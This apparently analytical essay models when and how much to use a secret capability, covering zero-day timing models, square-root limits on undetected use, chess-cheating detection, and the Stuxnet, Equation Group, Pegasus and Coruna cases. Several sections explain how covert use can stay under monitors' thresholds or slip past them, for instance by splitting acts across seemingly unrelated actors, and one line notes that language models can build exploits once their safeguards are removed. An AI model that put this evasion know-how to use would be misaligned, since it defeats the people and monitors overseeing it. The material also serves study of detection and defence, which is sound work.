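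AI now does much of the searching for software flaws. According to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a think-tank analysis, an AI model first discovered an unknown flaw in 2024, and reported discoveries stayed in single or double digits for most of 2025. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 found more than 500, and Anthropic then reported that Mythos had found thousands. *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes this as a change from sparse to dense sampling. Two people who each search a small part of a program will seldom find the same flaw, but two who search most of it often will. The post also predicts a difficult transition in 2026 and 2027 because repairs reach users slowly, which would keep some discovered flaws usable for a while.

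*Will intelligence agencies and hackers be incentivized to burn their stockpiled 0-days*, an informal post by a self-described non-expert, raises the possibility that spy agencies should use their stockpiled flaws before they expire, but also gives reasons for doubt. AI may not find the same flaws that skilled humans have kept in reserve. The most important uses may be so much more valuable than ordinary ones that waiting is still better, as in the case of rare large stakes. The post also suggests that agencies expecting their own AI tools would feel less urgency, because their present stock would be less valuable. The model implies the opposite on this last point, because an owner who can easily replace a flaw loses little by exposing it and so should use it for smaller gains.

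### What happens when the assumptions fail

In Axelrod and Iliev's model, the owner knows the resource's stealth (S) and persistence (P). They offer some benchmarks for estimating these, including a finding that the average zero-day attack lasted 312 days. If discovery were equally likely every day, that would imply a stealth of about 0.3 over a year. But stealth also depends on how alert the particular target is, and an AI developer has few past cases to average. The developer may not even know whether its advantage is private. OpenAI reportedly did not know this about the training approach behind o1.

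Small errors do little harm in the die example. With persistence 1.0 and stealth 0.5, any threshold from 3 to 5 yields at least 95% of the best value. Larger errors do more harm. If an owner believes those figures but the true ones are half as high, it waits for a 4 and loses about a sixth of the value it could have had.

Historical cases do not settle which estimates are right. Axelrod and Iliev attribute the early use of Stuxnet to low persistence, good stealth and high stakes. They suggest that Chinese military hackers, who spied routinely when the stakes were moderate, expected either low persistence or, against some targets, high stealth. Since nobody measured those quantities beforehand, an analyst can explain almost any early attack by choosing suitable values afterwards.

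The model also assumes that stakes vary randomly and are outside the actor's control. This suits a government waiting for a war that it does not control. But a company can partly choose the timing, for example by preparing a campaign before it seeks a law or a contract. It also knows the dates of elections and official announcements, so it need not treat future stakes as random. Axelrod and Iliev acknowledge that current stakes may predict later ones over short intervals, which makes the assumption weaker for AI, where leads may last only months.

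Paulson and Griffin, in *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, object that "stakes" is too vague to guide anyone, since in a polarised political setting every situation seems to be high-stakes. Their version drops the threshold and looks for the best date, τ, to deploy a weapon. They replace the stakes with a gain G(t) that can change over time, and add an explicit loss L(t), a negative number, for every period after discovery:

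V(τ) = (Pw)^τ·G(τ) + Σ w^t·[S^(t−τ)·G(t) + (1 − S^(t−τ))·L(t)], summed over all t after τ

The weapon produces gains until the target discovers it, and then the losses begin. If gains and losses are constant or shrink at a steady rate, it is best to deploy the weapon now or never, because waiting cannot make a good deployment better or a bad one worthwhile.

Losses after discovery make a large difference to the answer. With a gain of 5 per period, stealth of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.9, a loss of just 1.2 in each period after discovery is enough to make the answer "never", because the losses continue long after the gains have stopped. Axelrod and Iliev say that an owner should subtract such losses from the gain, but their examples include none, and in their model an exposed weapon is worth nothing. Prosecution, dismissal or a government order, however, can leave a company or an insider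 worse off than if they had never had the capability. Such penalties also weaken the argument for using a short lead carelessly, since illegal use can bring a prison sentence even if the lead would have ended within a month.

The formula mistakenly applies persistence only to the first gain, so a weapon that stopped working before deployment still produces later gains and losses. Correcting this does not change the now-or-never result for constant gains. A second result, for gains that rise and fall at random, is less certain. Paulson and Griffin simulated 10,000 such paths over ten periods and found that the best date was usually the last one when gains moved in small steps, but came near the start when they moved in large ones. They infer that volatility encourages early use, but in their version of the Stuxnet case, immediate use was the best choice less often when the steps were larger.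 The simulations also pick the best date using the whole path, which a real owner would not know in advance.

Neither model has an opponent who makes choices. *How Shall We Play a Game?* (Bao, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, 2017) describes earlier models that do, and that mostly favour acting at once. In one, whoever finds a flaw first should always attack, and in another, delay lowers the chance of winning. In the paper's own model, neither side knows what the other has found. The victim of an attack can study the tool and reuse it, and a repair can reveal the flaw to others who have not yet installed the repair. Under these conditions, attacking is no longer always best for at least one side. In one example, both sides do best by disclosing the flaw and repairing it, an option missing from a model in which the owner can only use a secret or wait.

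An owner's loss can also be smaller than assumed in the theoretical model, because an AI model stays useful after any single flaw it finds has stopped being useful. If one use always leaves 70% of the future value intact, an owner who cares only about average results should treat it like a 70% chance of keeping everything. A developer should therefore estimate stealth separately for a single flaw and for the AI model that finds flaws. The estimate for the AI model will usually be much higher.

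Using the model may even lengthen the owner's lead. Trading profits can buy computing power, and a model that helps with research can help to build its successor. The owner may therefore be more likely to stay ahead by using the model than by leaving it idle. In that case, S exceeds P, the threshold falls below zero, and the owner should use the model even if it brings no immediate gain.

Finally, the owner can often choose how much to use a capability as well as when. A smaller trade or a shorter intrusion gains less but is easier to hide. The owner should increase use only until the additional gain no longer covers the future value lost by making the secret easier to discover. If the secret has more future value, the owner should use it less now.

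## How much can be gained by using a capability too little to be noticed?

An owner can gain something by using a secret capability so weakly that the results still look normal, but the hidden total grows only with the square root of the number of uses. Suppose each act beats the normal result by ε on average, and normal results vary from one act to the next with a standard deviation, or typical spread, of σ. After n acts the total excess is nε. Luck alone makes the total vary by only about σ√n, because good and bad luck partly cancel out. A watcher who divides the excess by this variation gets a score:

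score = nε / (σ√n) = ε√n / σ

To keep the expected score at or below z, the owner can gain at most zσ√n in total over n acts, or an average of zσ/√n per act. Doubling the total gain takes four times as many acts, each gaining half as much.

In the table, σ is 1 and the watcher raises an alarm at a score of 3. Luck moves the actual score above or below the expected one, so an owner with an expected score of 3 sets off the alarm half the time.

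| Use of the capability | Chance of an alarm | Gain over 100 acts | Gain over 10,000 acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0 | 0 |
| Expected score of 1 | 2% | 10 | 100 |
| Expected score of 3 | 50% | 30 | 300 |
| Open use, gaining 1 per act | Almost 100% | 100 | 10,000 |

An owner who accepts a 2% risk of being noticed gains a tenth of what open use would bring over 100 acts, and a hundredth over 10,000 acts. Each act also uses resources, if only computing time. If those resources are worth 0.01 per act, an owner with an expected score of 1 does best with 2,500 acts, which gain 50 and use resources worth 25, because further acts would use more than they add.

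The same arithmetic applies to Halden, the invented grain forecaster that correctly forecast nineteen harvests out of twenty when the best public forecasters got thirteen right. At the public success rate, the number of correct forecasts in twenty has a standard deviation of about 2.1, so Halden's six extra successes give it a score of 2.8. To keep its expected score at 1, Halden could have about two extra successes in twenty harvests, or four in eighty.

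### The square-root limit in covert communication

Engineers have proved a limit of the same form for hidden radio messages. Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012), in *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*, consider a sender, Alice, who wants to reach a receiver, Bob, without letting a watcher, Willie, discover that she is transmitting. Willie's readings contain random noise. Over n readings, the total noise power varies around its average by an amount proportional to √n, and Alice's signal has to fit within that variation. She can therefore send a number of bits proportional to √n. If the number of bits grows faster than √n, then as n increases, either Willie almost certainly detects her or Bob cannot read her messages reliably.

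The theorem rests on three assumptions:

- The noise at both receivers follows a bell curve, has constant average power and is independent from one reading to the next.
- Alice and Bob share a long enough secret that Willie lacks. He may know everything else about their system.
- Alice knows a minimum level for the noise at Willie's receiver. If she does not, her messages must grow more slowly than √n.

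The square root arises because, in statistical tests generally, the evidence a weak signal adds to each reading rises with the square of its power. If Alice halves her power, each reading gives Willie a quarter of the evidence, so she can use four times as many readings at the same risk and send about twice as much. The proofs show that she can stay hidden within the limit even if Willie uses the best possible test, and that a simple power meter is enough to detect her if she exceeds it. A better test may reduce the amount she can send, but that amount will still grow with the square root of the number of readings.

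Bash and his co-authors set a stricter standard of safety than an alarm at 3. They require the watcher's rates of false alarms and missed detections to add up to nearly 1 wherever he sets his alarm, so that he does little better than guessing. An owner with an expected score of 1 does not meet this standard, because a watcher who lowered the alarm to 0.5 would catch that owner 69% of the time, though he would also accuse 31% of honest people. To keep the two error rates adding up to at least 0.9, the owner would have to hold the expected score to about 0.25, which allows a gain of 2.5 over 100 acts or 25 over 10,000. Much of the room for hidden use therefore comes from the watcher's reluctance to accuse honest people.

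A similar limit applies to steganography, which means hiding messages inside ordinary objects such as digital images. Andrew Ker and colleagues argued in *The square root law of steganographic capacity* that, under certain conditions, the amount of data an image can hide is proportional to the square root of its size, and they tested this on three real hiding methods. *Information-Theoretic Limits for Steganography in Multimedia* (2021) gives the example of an image with four times as many elements, which can hide only twice as many bits at the same risk of detection.

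According to Bash, Goeckel and colleagues (2015), in *Hiding Information in Noise*, this limit applies when the watcher has a complete statistical model of ordinary images and the hider does not. Even then, efficient coding lets the message grow slightly faster than the square root of the image's size, because the recipient gets the image without noise. A hider who has the complete model can make altered images match the statistics of ordinary ones exactly, and the message can then grow in proportion to the image's size. *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* expresses doubt that anyone will ever have such a model for digital media. Bash and colleagues cite a later result that a model estimated from the images themselves can be enough, since a larger image also gives the hider more to learn from.

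*Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) recommends treating the square-root law with caution for this reason, and attributes the conflicting results to disagreement about which hiding methods are realistic. Security also depends on an image's content as well as its size. *A study on the invariance in security whatever the dimension of images* (2023) notes that a uniform image hides data much less securely than a richly textured one, so the law can't be used in practice as it stands. In the score, texture raises σ.

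For radio and digital channels, *Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection* (Wang, Wornell and Zheng, 2015) states more exactly that the square-root limit holds as long as Alice cannot mix her active signals so that together they look like silence. Such perfect imitation is less useful to someone who wants money or votes. A message need not change any total that the watcher measures, but a gain in money or votes is an excess over the normal total. A watcher who measures that total will see the gain build up, so imitation helps only if the watcher measures something else.

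### Few engine moves, large gains in chess

Chess offers unusually direct evidence about limited use of a superior capability, because anyone with a phone can consult an engine, a program far stronger than the world champion. People who monitor chess for cheating mostly examine a player's moves rather than the results the cheater wants to improve.

FIDE, the international chess federation, relies on a statistical screen developed by the computer scientist Kenneth Regan. *Chess Signatures of Play* (Turk and Polson, 2026) describes how it works. For each position, Regan's model estimates the probability that an honest player of a given skill would choose the engine's favourite move. The screen adds up these probabilities to get an expected number of matches, subtracts it from the actual number, and divides the difference by the variation that luck would produce. It raises a flag at a score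 of about 4.

Suppose a player normally finds the engine's favourite move in half of all positions. Over 400 positions, or about ten games, the number of matches has an average of 200 and a standard deviation of 10, so a score of 4 takes 40 extra matches. Over 1,600 positions it takes 80, which is half as many per game. Using one engine move per game adds only half a match on average, because the player would have found half of those moves anyway, so the expected score would take 640 games to reach 4. If the player would never have found the moves unaided, each would add a full match, and it would take about 160 games.

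A lower threshold would catch more cheats but also flag more honest players. Among 10,000 honest players, a threshold of 3 would flag about 13 by chance, and a threshold of 4 about 0.3. Regan has cautioned that screening many players and events produces impressive scores by chance. The former world champion Vladimir Kramnik made this kind of mistake in November 2023, when he insinuated that Hikaru Nakamura's 45.5 points from 46 online games were too improbable to be honest. Chess.com had generated nearly 2,000 reports on Nakamura's games and found no cheating.

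Keren (2026), in *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, measured how much a chess cheat gains from limited help. He set two copies of an engine to play at somewhat above beginner level, and let a full-strength engine choose a few of White's moves. He counted a win as 1 and a draw as 0.5, and averaged each result over a million games.

| Engine moves allowed per game | Average score, moments chosen at random | Average score, moments chosen well |
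|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.515 | 0.515 |
| 1 | 0.512 | 0.705 |
| 2 | 0.533 | 0.822 |
| 3 | 0.553 | 0.838 |
| 4 | 0.570 | 0.907 |
| 5 | 0.585 | Not tested |

Using one engine move at a random moment gave no benefit, but using one at a well-chosen moment helped more than using five at random. By the standard rating formula, one well-chosen move added about 140 points to White's playing strength, and two added about 255. The figures for three and four moves come from a simpler rule for choosing the moments, so they probably understate the possible gain.

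These results are for engines, which are better than people at turning a good position into a win. Keren compared the results with human games at the same level and estimated that one well-chosen move would give a human player an average score of about 0.63. A human cheat would also need a way to recognise the right moment. In the experiment, a strong engine did this by watching the whole game.

Such light use is hard to detect from the moves. Turk and Polson built a test that checks whether accuracy rises when positions become difficult, and tried it on simulated players over 40 games with 40 analysed moves each. The test had almost no chance of catching a cheat who took five or fewer engine moves per game. The chance was 15% at eight moves, 79% at twelve and close to 100% at twenty. They also prove that some assisted play leaves Regan's score unchanged.

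The two papers suggest that a cheat can gain a great deal before a monitor of this kind detects the cheating, though their simulated players do not correspond. The improvement is still visible in the results. A player who averages 0.705 per game instead of 0.515, with a standard deviation of at most 0.5, reaches an expected z-score of 3 on results alone after about 60 games. But honest players improve too, which protects the cheat. A rating system counts better results as greater skill and raises the player's expected score, so the cheating gradually becomes part of the player's normal level.

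### When an owner can exceed the limit

As the rating example suggests, the limit holds only if the watcher knows what is normal. If the watcher knows the normal average only to within 0.1 per act, an owner can gain 0.1 on every act indefinitely, because the watcher cannot distinguish the gain from a slightly higher normal average. This yields only 10 over 100 acts, but it yields 1,000 over 10,000 acts, compared with the 300 that an expected score of 3 would otherwise allow. After 900 acts, the owner can hide more gain behind the watcher's uncertainty about the average than behind luck.

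Covert communication has the same exception. Bash and colleagues explain that if noise power fluctuates randomly, even within known bounds, Willie has no constant baseline and Alice's messages can grow in proportion to n. *From Classical to Quantum Channels* (2026) lists other conditions that can do this, including a friendly jammer whose random signals confuse Willie. The jammer doesn't have to be on Alice's side. *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (2016) considers one that Willie installed for another purpose. But *On Covert Communication with Noise Uncertainty* (2016) objects that much of this work judges secrecy by Willie's worst case. A real watcher will often be better informed, so the hider has less protection than the proofs imply.

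A new trading firm, for example, has no past results to compare with its current ones. Its regulator can still compare it with similar firms, which reduces the uncertainty but does not eliminate it.

Willie is also less likely to detect a message if he doesn't know when to look. If the message lasts a few seconds at an unknown time of day, he has to test the whole day's noise, so Alice can send more without being detected. This matters most for occasional use, since an owner who uses a capability every day leaves evidence whenever the watcher looks.

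An owner can also exceed the limit if the acts seem to come from many unrelated people. If 100 apparent actors each carry out 100 acts at an expected score of 3, each gains 30, for a total of 3,000. A single actor carrying out 10,000 acts at the same score could gain only 300. The advantage lasts only while nobody connects the actors, because a watcher who treats them as one would find a combined score of 30.

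Finally, the limit applies to the sum of many comparable gains, but some goals need only one success. A single result gives a watcher nothing to average, and its value may have little to do with how unusual it looks. Keren's well-chosen move and his random one each add at most one matching move to the record, but only the well-chosen one improves the result. An owner who waits for stakes above the threshold in Axelrod and Iliev's model relies on the same difference between how much a use gains and how unusual it looks. One vote in a legislature or one contract may be worth more than years of small gains. But this protects the owner only from statistical detection, because people investigate important events individually, and in a market a very large order moves the price by itself.

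### When the safe amount is smaller

An owner who stays within the limit for each watcher can still exceed it when the watchers share data. Suppose four exchanges each see 2,500 of the owner's 10,000 trades. If the owner accepts an expected score of 3 on each exchange, it can gain 150 on each, or 600 in total. Once the exchanges combine their records, the expected score rises to 6. Combining evidence also helps anyone who tests many texts from one source for signs of AI writing.

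Watchers can also combine different kinds of evidence. Turk and Polson found that a measure of overall accuracy and their own measure of timing each missed a type of cheat that the other caught. In tests that again used simulated players, a detector using both measures correctly told an assisted game from an honest one about 99% of the time for one type of cheat and 94% for the other.

The use also becomes easier to detect the longer it continues. A gain of 0.1 per act produces an expected score of 1 after 100 acts, 3 after 900 and 10 after 10,000. An owner who starts at a rate that is safe for a short period must therefore keep reducing it. To choose a safe rate at the start, the owner must know how long the use will continue and how long anyone will keep the records.

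Later watchers may also understand normal results better. *Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information* (Ahmadi, Deppe and colleagues, 2026) assumes that Willie has all the information he could physically obtain, and lets him subtract his best estimate of every public signal and test what is left. Alice's limit still grows with √n, but its size depends on the noise that Willie cannot remove. By the same reasoning, an analyst who learns to explain three-quarters of the variance in normal results halves σ and doubles the score of everything already on record. A trading history whose expected score was 3 when the owner made the trades would then have an expected score of 6.

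Each new test gives the watcher another chance to accuse someone honest. Turk and Polson use a running measure of evidence that keeps the chance of ever flagging an honest player below 1%, however often an organiser checks. In matches of up to 60 games, it caught 98% of simulated players who relied heavily on an engine, half of them within about 14 games, and flagged none in 400 honest matches. It caught fewer than 3% of those who used mild help. If the help is slight enough, the measure shrinks on average from game to game, so a longer match would not expose the player. A test on the total would eventually detect even slight help if it continued and the watcher knew the player's honest level.

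## What happened to secret cyber capabilities once they were used?

The victim of a cyber attack may need only one copy of the attacker's code to suspect something, while an observer who sees only results may need hundreds of them. Even so, the best-known secret cyber tools worked for months or years before the public heard of them. The table shows when outsiders learned of the act, the actor, the capability and the method in four cases.

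| Case | Known use before the public learned of it | Act | Actor | Capability | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | About 17 months | Mid-2010 | June 2012, from press reports | Late 2010 | Late 2010 |
| Equation Group tools | About 14 years | February 2015 | Never officially confirmed | February 2015 | One rival by March 2016, everyone by April 2017 |
| Pegasus exploit of 2021 | About 7 months | September 2021 | September 2021 (the seller) | August 2016, from an earlier version | September 2021 |
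| Coruna | At least a year | March 2026 | Maker still in dispute | March 2026 | A second user by summer 2025, the public in March 2026 |

The maker's identity was the last detail to become public, or remains unconfirmed, in every case except Pegasus, which a known company sells. In the Equation Group and Coruna cases, others were using the method before anyone published it.

### Stuxnet

Stuxnet targeted Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The worm made some centrifuges speed up in short bursts, which damaged them without destroying them outright, and kept the control panel from showing the change. It erased itself when it finished. Axelrod and Iliev report that it escaped detection for 17 months and temporarily disabled about 1,000 of the plant's 5,000 centrifuges.

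The worm could travel on flash drives and between machines that shared a printer, and copies escaped from Natanz. In June 2010 a small security firm in Belarus found one on a customer's malfunctioning computer. Until then, the broken centrifuges had not revealed the worm. By the end of the year, researchers had worked out from the code that it attacked centrifuges. In June 2012 David Sanger of the *New York Times* reported that the United States and Israel had built it. Neither government has acknowledged this.

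Analysts and officials disagree about how much the attack achieved. Axelrod and Iliev put the delay to Iran's programme at about six months, since the worm damaged only a fifth of the centrifuges and Iran seems to have repaired them within two months. American officials told Sanger that the delay was 18 months to two years. The analyst Ivanka Barzashka argued in 2013 that Iran's enrichment capacity grew during the period of the attacks. The estimates differ partly because nobody knows how quickly Iran would have progressed otherwise. Most of the damage came before the worm was discovered.

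Within weeks of Stuxnet's exposure, ordinary criminals were using one of the Windows flaws it had relied on. The part that controlled the centrifuges was much harder to reuse because it had been written for one plant's equipment. Operators of power stations and factories elsewhere learned that such sabotage was possible. Axelrod and Iliev count this as a benefit to the United States, since its own infrastructure was vulnerable too, and count the broken precedent against industrial sabotage as a cost.

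Shortly after the discovery, Iran attacked the oil company Saudi Aramco, and the attack spread to 30,000 workstations. Stuxnet may have motivated this attack more than it taught Iran how to carry it out. The attacking program contained mistakes that suggested haste, the company noticed the attack at once, and its staff cleaned up within four days. An owner deciding whether to use a secret tool should therefore count retaliation among the possible losses, even if nobody can copy the tool.

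### The Equation Group's tools

In February 2015 the Russian security company Kaspersky described a set of advanced spying tools and named their makers the Equation Group. It had found victims in more than 30 countries and signs of activity since at least 2001. One of the group's worms, from 2008, used two of the zero-days that later appeared in Stuxnet, so the two worms probably came from the same people or from groups that worked together. Reusing the flaws had connected operations that each looked anonymous on their own. Most analysts believe the group belongs to the US National Security Agency (NSA), which has never confirmed it.

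Kaspersky's report revealed what the Equation Group could do without releasing its tools, but a rival had some of them soon afterwards. Symantec's *Buckeye*, published in 2019, is about a spying group of that name, widely linked to China. On 31 March 2016, Buckeye attacked a target in Hong Kong with a variant of an Equation Group backdoor, a program that gives an intruder continuing access to a computer. An hour later it attacked an educational institution in Belgium.

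Symantec does not know how Buckeye got the backdoor. It thinks the best-supported explanation is that Buckeye recorded network traffic during an Equation Group attack and rebuilt the tool from that traffic. Buckeye never used the software with which the Equation Group managed its tools, which suggests that it had only a few pieces. Symantec thinks it less likely that Buckeye broke into a poorly secured server or got the tools from a disloyal member of the Equation Group.

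If Symantec is right, an owner can reveal its method by attacking someone who records network traffic. The imitator can also improve on the original. Buckeye delivered the backdoor with its own exploit tool, which relied on an additional zero-day, and within six months it had extended that tool to newer versions of Windows. It had no reason to announce this, because a rival who wants to use a copied tool needs secrecy as much as the original owner does. Microsoft did not fix the additional flaw until March 2019, three years after Buckeye's first known use of it.

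The Equation Group's larger loss came through theft. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began releasing tools that it said came from the Equation Group and offered the rest to the highest bidder. Its final large release, in April 2017, included EternalBlue, an exploit for Windows. The *Washington Post* reported that the NSA had used EternalBlue for more than five years and had told Microsoft about the flaw after learning of the theft.

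Microsoft issued a patch in March 2017, a month before the release, but many organisations had not installed it. In May, ransomware called WannaCry used EternalBlue to spread around the world, locking people's files and demanding payment. In June, EternalBlue was also used by NotPetya, which looked like ransomware but destroyed data, and which spread from Ukraine to large companies elsewhere. Western governments blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russian military intelligence for NotPetya.

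An attack exposes only the tools the attacker sends, and at first only to the target or someone monitoring the target. A theft can expose a whole collection, including tools the owner has never used, and the thief decides who receives them. If the *Post*'s account is correct, the NSA used EternalBlue for more than five years without losing it, then lost it in a single theft. Saving a tool for a better occasion does not protect it from theft, so in the timing model an owner who fears theft should use the tool sooner.

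### Pegasus and the effect of many clients

Pegasus is phone spyware that the Israeli company NSO Group sells to governments. In August 2016 Ahmed Mansoor, a human rights activist in the United Arab Emirates, received text messages with suspicious links. He sent them to Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, which used them to obtain the spyware. Within about ten days, Apple had fixed the flaws that Pegasus exploited.

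Later versions of Pegasus could infect a phone without any action by its owner, so targets no longer had a suspicious link to pass on, but infected phones still held traces. Citizen Lab examined a Saudi activist's phone in March 2021 and later found an exploit, which it named FORCEDENTRY, in a backup of the phone. It sent the files to Apple on 7 September, and Apple released a fix six days later. NSO's clients had been using the exploit since at least February. In September 2023 Citizen Lab found another Pegasus exploit on the phone of an employee of a Washington civil society organisation, and Apple fixed those flaws too.

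When Apple repairs a flaw, every client loses the exploit that relied on it, including clients whose operations nobody has noticed. Suppose each client has an independent 5% chance per year of exposing the exploit. The chance that at least one client exposes it within a year is 40% with ten clients and 87% with forty.

Clients also have less reason to be careful than a sole owner would. If forty clients benefit equally from an exploit, each loses only a fortieth of the exploit's future value when it stops working. A client who considers only its own loss will therefore use the exploit on targets worth a fortieth as much as those a sole owner would wait for. NSO can discourage this by charging for each target, but a government that wants to read a journalist's messages may pay. Journalists and activists are also risky targets for the seller, because some have their phones checked by specialists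 who might find the exploit.

Companies whose products NSO attacks can sue as well as fix the flaws. WhatsApp sued NSO in 2019 over an attack on about 1,400 of its users. According to the Knight Institute's *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2026), the court found for WhatsApp in late 2024, a jury awarded damages in 2025, and the judge then issued a permanent injunction. CyberScoop's *Judge forbids NSO Group from targeting WhatsApp users* reports that the same ruling cut the punitive damages from $167.3 million to $4 million. The final judgment was $4,447,190, according to Mealey's' *Stay Of Injunction Pending Appeal Denied In Meta Fraud Suit* (2025), and in December 2025 the judge refused to suspend the injunction while NSO appealed. In May 2026 the appeal was before the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, where the Knight Institute filed a brief.

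NSO seems to have feared the injunction more than the damages. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *NSO Group appeals order requiring it to stop targeting WhatsApp* reports that NSO told the judge that losing access to WhatsApp's systems could "put NSO's entire enterprise at risk". NSO had every reason to exaggerate because it was asking the court for relief, but the statement is at least plausible. NSO could replace an exploit that Apple had disabled, whereas the injunction forbids it to attack WhatsApp with any exploit. The lawsuit also exposed the company in a way that no technical analysis could. EPIC's *When courts reach the merits spyware loses* notes that WhatsApp's lawyers questioned NSO witnesses under oath, and that NSO witnesses testified at the trial.

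### Coruna

Coruna is a toolkit for breaking into iPhones, with 23 exploits arranged in five complete sequences, each of which can take over a phone. It works on versions of Apple's software released between September 2019 and December 2023. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026), published on 3 March, traces three successive users:

- In February 2025 Google captured parts of the toolkit when a customer of a commercial surveillance company was using it against selected targets.
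- In the summer a suspected Russian espionage group placed it on compromised Ukrainian websites, where it attacked only selected visitors from one area.
- By the end of the year criminals operating from China had put it on a large number of fake financial websites, where it attacked any vulnerable iPhone and searched it for cryptocurrency wallets.

The last group was also the least careful. It once used a version meant for testing, which exposed the exploits and the developers' names for them. Google had collected only pieces of the toolkit from the two earlier users, but this time it could recover all of it. Once several groups have copies of a tool, its secrecy depends on the least careful group, which the original owner may not know about.

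Kaspersky (2026) compared Coruna's code with that of Operation Triangulation, a spying campaign it had exposed in June 2023 after finding it on its own employees' phones. It concluded that Coruna is a later version of the same software and that one author wrote the central exploits in both. The developers wrote two of those exploits after the 2023 exposure. They had lost an operation and the use of particular flaws, but kept the skill and most of the software they needed to continue.

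Who developed Coruna remains unsettled. iVerify's *Coruna Exploit* (2026), a report by a phone security company that independently studied the toolkit, says that a state almost certainly built it, "very likely the United States". Franceschi-Bicchierai's *L3Harris faces scrutiny over lapses in downstream due diligence* (2026) cites two anonymous former employees of L3Harris, an American defence contractor, who said that its hacking division, Trenchant, had built at least part of Coruna. L3Harris did not respond to his request for comment. Kaspersky's comparison makes it more likely that Coruna came from a single long-standing developer than that it was assembled from borrowed parts, but similar code does not show which country paid for it.

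How the toolkit got out is even less certain. Google says the route is unclear but suggests there is an active market in second-hand exploits. Some accounts suggest the source was Peter Williams, a former general manager of Trenchant. According to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, he admitted stealing eight exploit components over three years and selling them to a Russian broker whose customers include the Russian government. Schneier on Security's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (2026) repeats the suggestion that he was the source of Coruna but calls it speculation. The dates and the buyer fit, but court records do not specify what Williams stole.

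Whether or not the Williams case explains Coruna, it shows how long an insider can keep selling secrets. Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* reports that Williams first contacted the broker in April 2022. Trenchant learned only in October 2024 that a foreign broker had one of its components, and it then assigned Williams to oversee the internal inquiry. He made his last sale in June 2025, days before he met with the FBI.

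Williams received at least $1.3 million, under contracts that promised him more than $4 million, and admitted costing his employer $35 million. An insider can therefore find it worthwhile to sell a capability for a small fraction of its value to the company. Williams also lost control of what he sold. He discovered that a South Korean broker was using code he had written and sold to the Russian broker, and American officials say the Russian broker resold some of the tools to at least one unauthorised user.

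### How long flaws stay secret and useful

These cases are a poor guide to how long an ordinary secret flaw lasts, because they are famous and exclude tools that remain undiscovered. Ablon and Bogart (2017) had better evidence for *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND Corporation study. They obtained data on more than 200 zero-days from a private group that developed exploits, and checked when each flaw became public. On average, an exploit lasted 6.9 years after the initial discovery of its flaw. A quarter lasted less than a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. Outsiders would find and disclose about 5.7% of a given stock of flaws within a year.

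That rate is higher than the browser figures Axelrod and Iliev used, which imply that outsiders rediscover less than 2% of flaws a year. Both estimates come from a time when people did most of the searching. Axelrod and Iliev also cite a 312-day average for zero-day attacks, which measures how long attackers used a flaw before somebody noticed. That average leaves out attacks that nobody has found, so the true figure is probably higher.

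Whether AI shortens these lifetimes depends on how much its discoveries overlap with the flaws people already hold. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws and an intelligence agency secretly holds 20 of them. If defenders find and repair 10 flaws at random, the agency will lose 0.2 flaws on average, and usually none. If AI lets them repair 300, it will lose six on average. Mythos Preview found thousands of flaws, but that doesn't show whether AI shortens these lifetimes, because only someone with access to a private stock, as Ablon and Bogart had, can measure the overlap.

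If outsiders searched faster, owners would also have reason to act sooner. If outsiders found 57% of a stock of flaws each year instead of 5.7%, and each use halved a flaw's chance of surviving, the best threshold in the earlier die example would fall from 3 to 1.

However, a flaw can remain useful after its discovery. Apple repaired one of the main flaws Coruna used in January 2024, but all three Coruna users that Google traced were exploiting it in 2025 on phones without the update. *MoldyRoost* (Roshan and Stein, 2026) describes criminals who were still spreading Coruna and newer toolkits through online advertisements in November 2026. It links more than 480 advertising domains to the operation, which had targeted people in over 47 countries.

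AI may make this period more dangerous by helping attackers turn a published repair into an exploit before people have updated. SecurityWeek's *Nation-State iOS Exploit Kit ‘Coruna’ Found Powering Global Attacks* links to a report that public language models can build working exploits once their safeguards are removed, which increases this risk. AI could therefore shorten the time when only the original owner can use a flaw and increase the harm others do with it afterwards. The original owner gains little from this added harm, because well-protected targets, such as governments, are usually the first to update.

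### What carries over to an AI capability

Repairing flaws does not remove the skill of the people who write exploits, just as it does not remove an AI model's ability to find more flaws. NSO continued to find ways into iPhones after Apple's repairs in 2016 and 2021, and Coruna's developers kept writing exploits after Kaspersky exposed their earlier work. A developer with an AI model that finds flaws may recover faster, since it can run many copies of the model at once.

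Rivals also get less from captured traces of an AI model's use than from those of a cyber tool. If Buckeye did rebuild the Equation Group's backdoor from network traffic, it was able to because the traffic contained most of the backdoor. A rival who captures an exploit written by an AI model gets the exploit, but not the model's weights or the training that produced them.

Selling access to Coruna apparently meant giving up control of it, but an AI developer can keep its model on its own computers, watch what clients do with it and cut off careless ones. However, the records it keeps for this purpose would show investigators who used the model and against whom. NSO's experience suggests that courts are a greater threat than software patches to a company with a known name and offices.

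Theft is the greater danger for an AI developer. The Shadow Brokers published a collection of finished tools, and each became much less useful against well-defended targets once software companies fixed the flaws it exploited. Someone who stole a model's weights could use the model to find new flaws even after all the old ones were fixed. Using the model sparingly does not prevent theft, and a developer that has kept its capability secret cannot easily warn potential victims without revealing that it exists.

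## How do prices reveal what an informed trader knows?

A trader who buys on private knowledge pushes up the price. Halden, the invented grain forecaster, wants to buy heavily before a bad harvest report, but each purchase makes the next one more expensive. Kyle (1985), in *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*, worked out how much such a trader should buy, how much it can earn, and how much of its knowledge the price reveals.

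His model has three kinds of participant, who all trade the same share:

- *The informed trader* knows what the share will turn out to be worth, v. Everyone else knows only that v averages p0, with a standard deviation of σv.
- *Noise traders* buy and sell for reasons that have nothing to do with v, such as a need for cash. Their combined order averages zero, with a standard deviation of σu.
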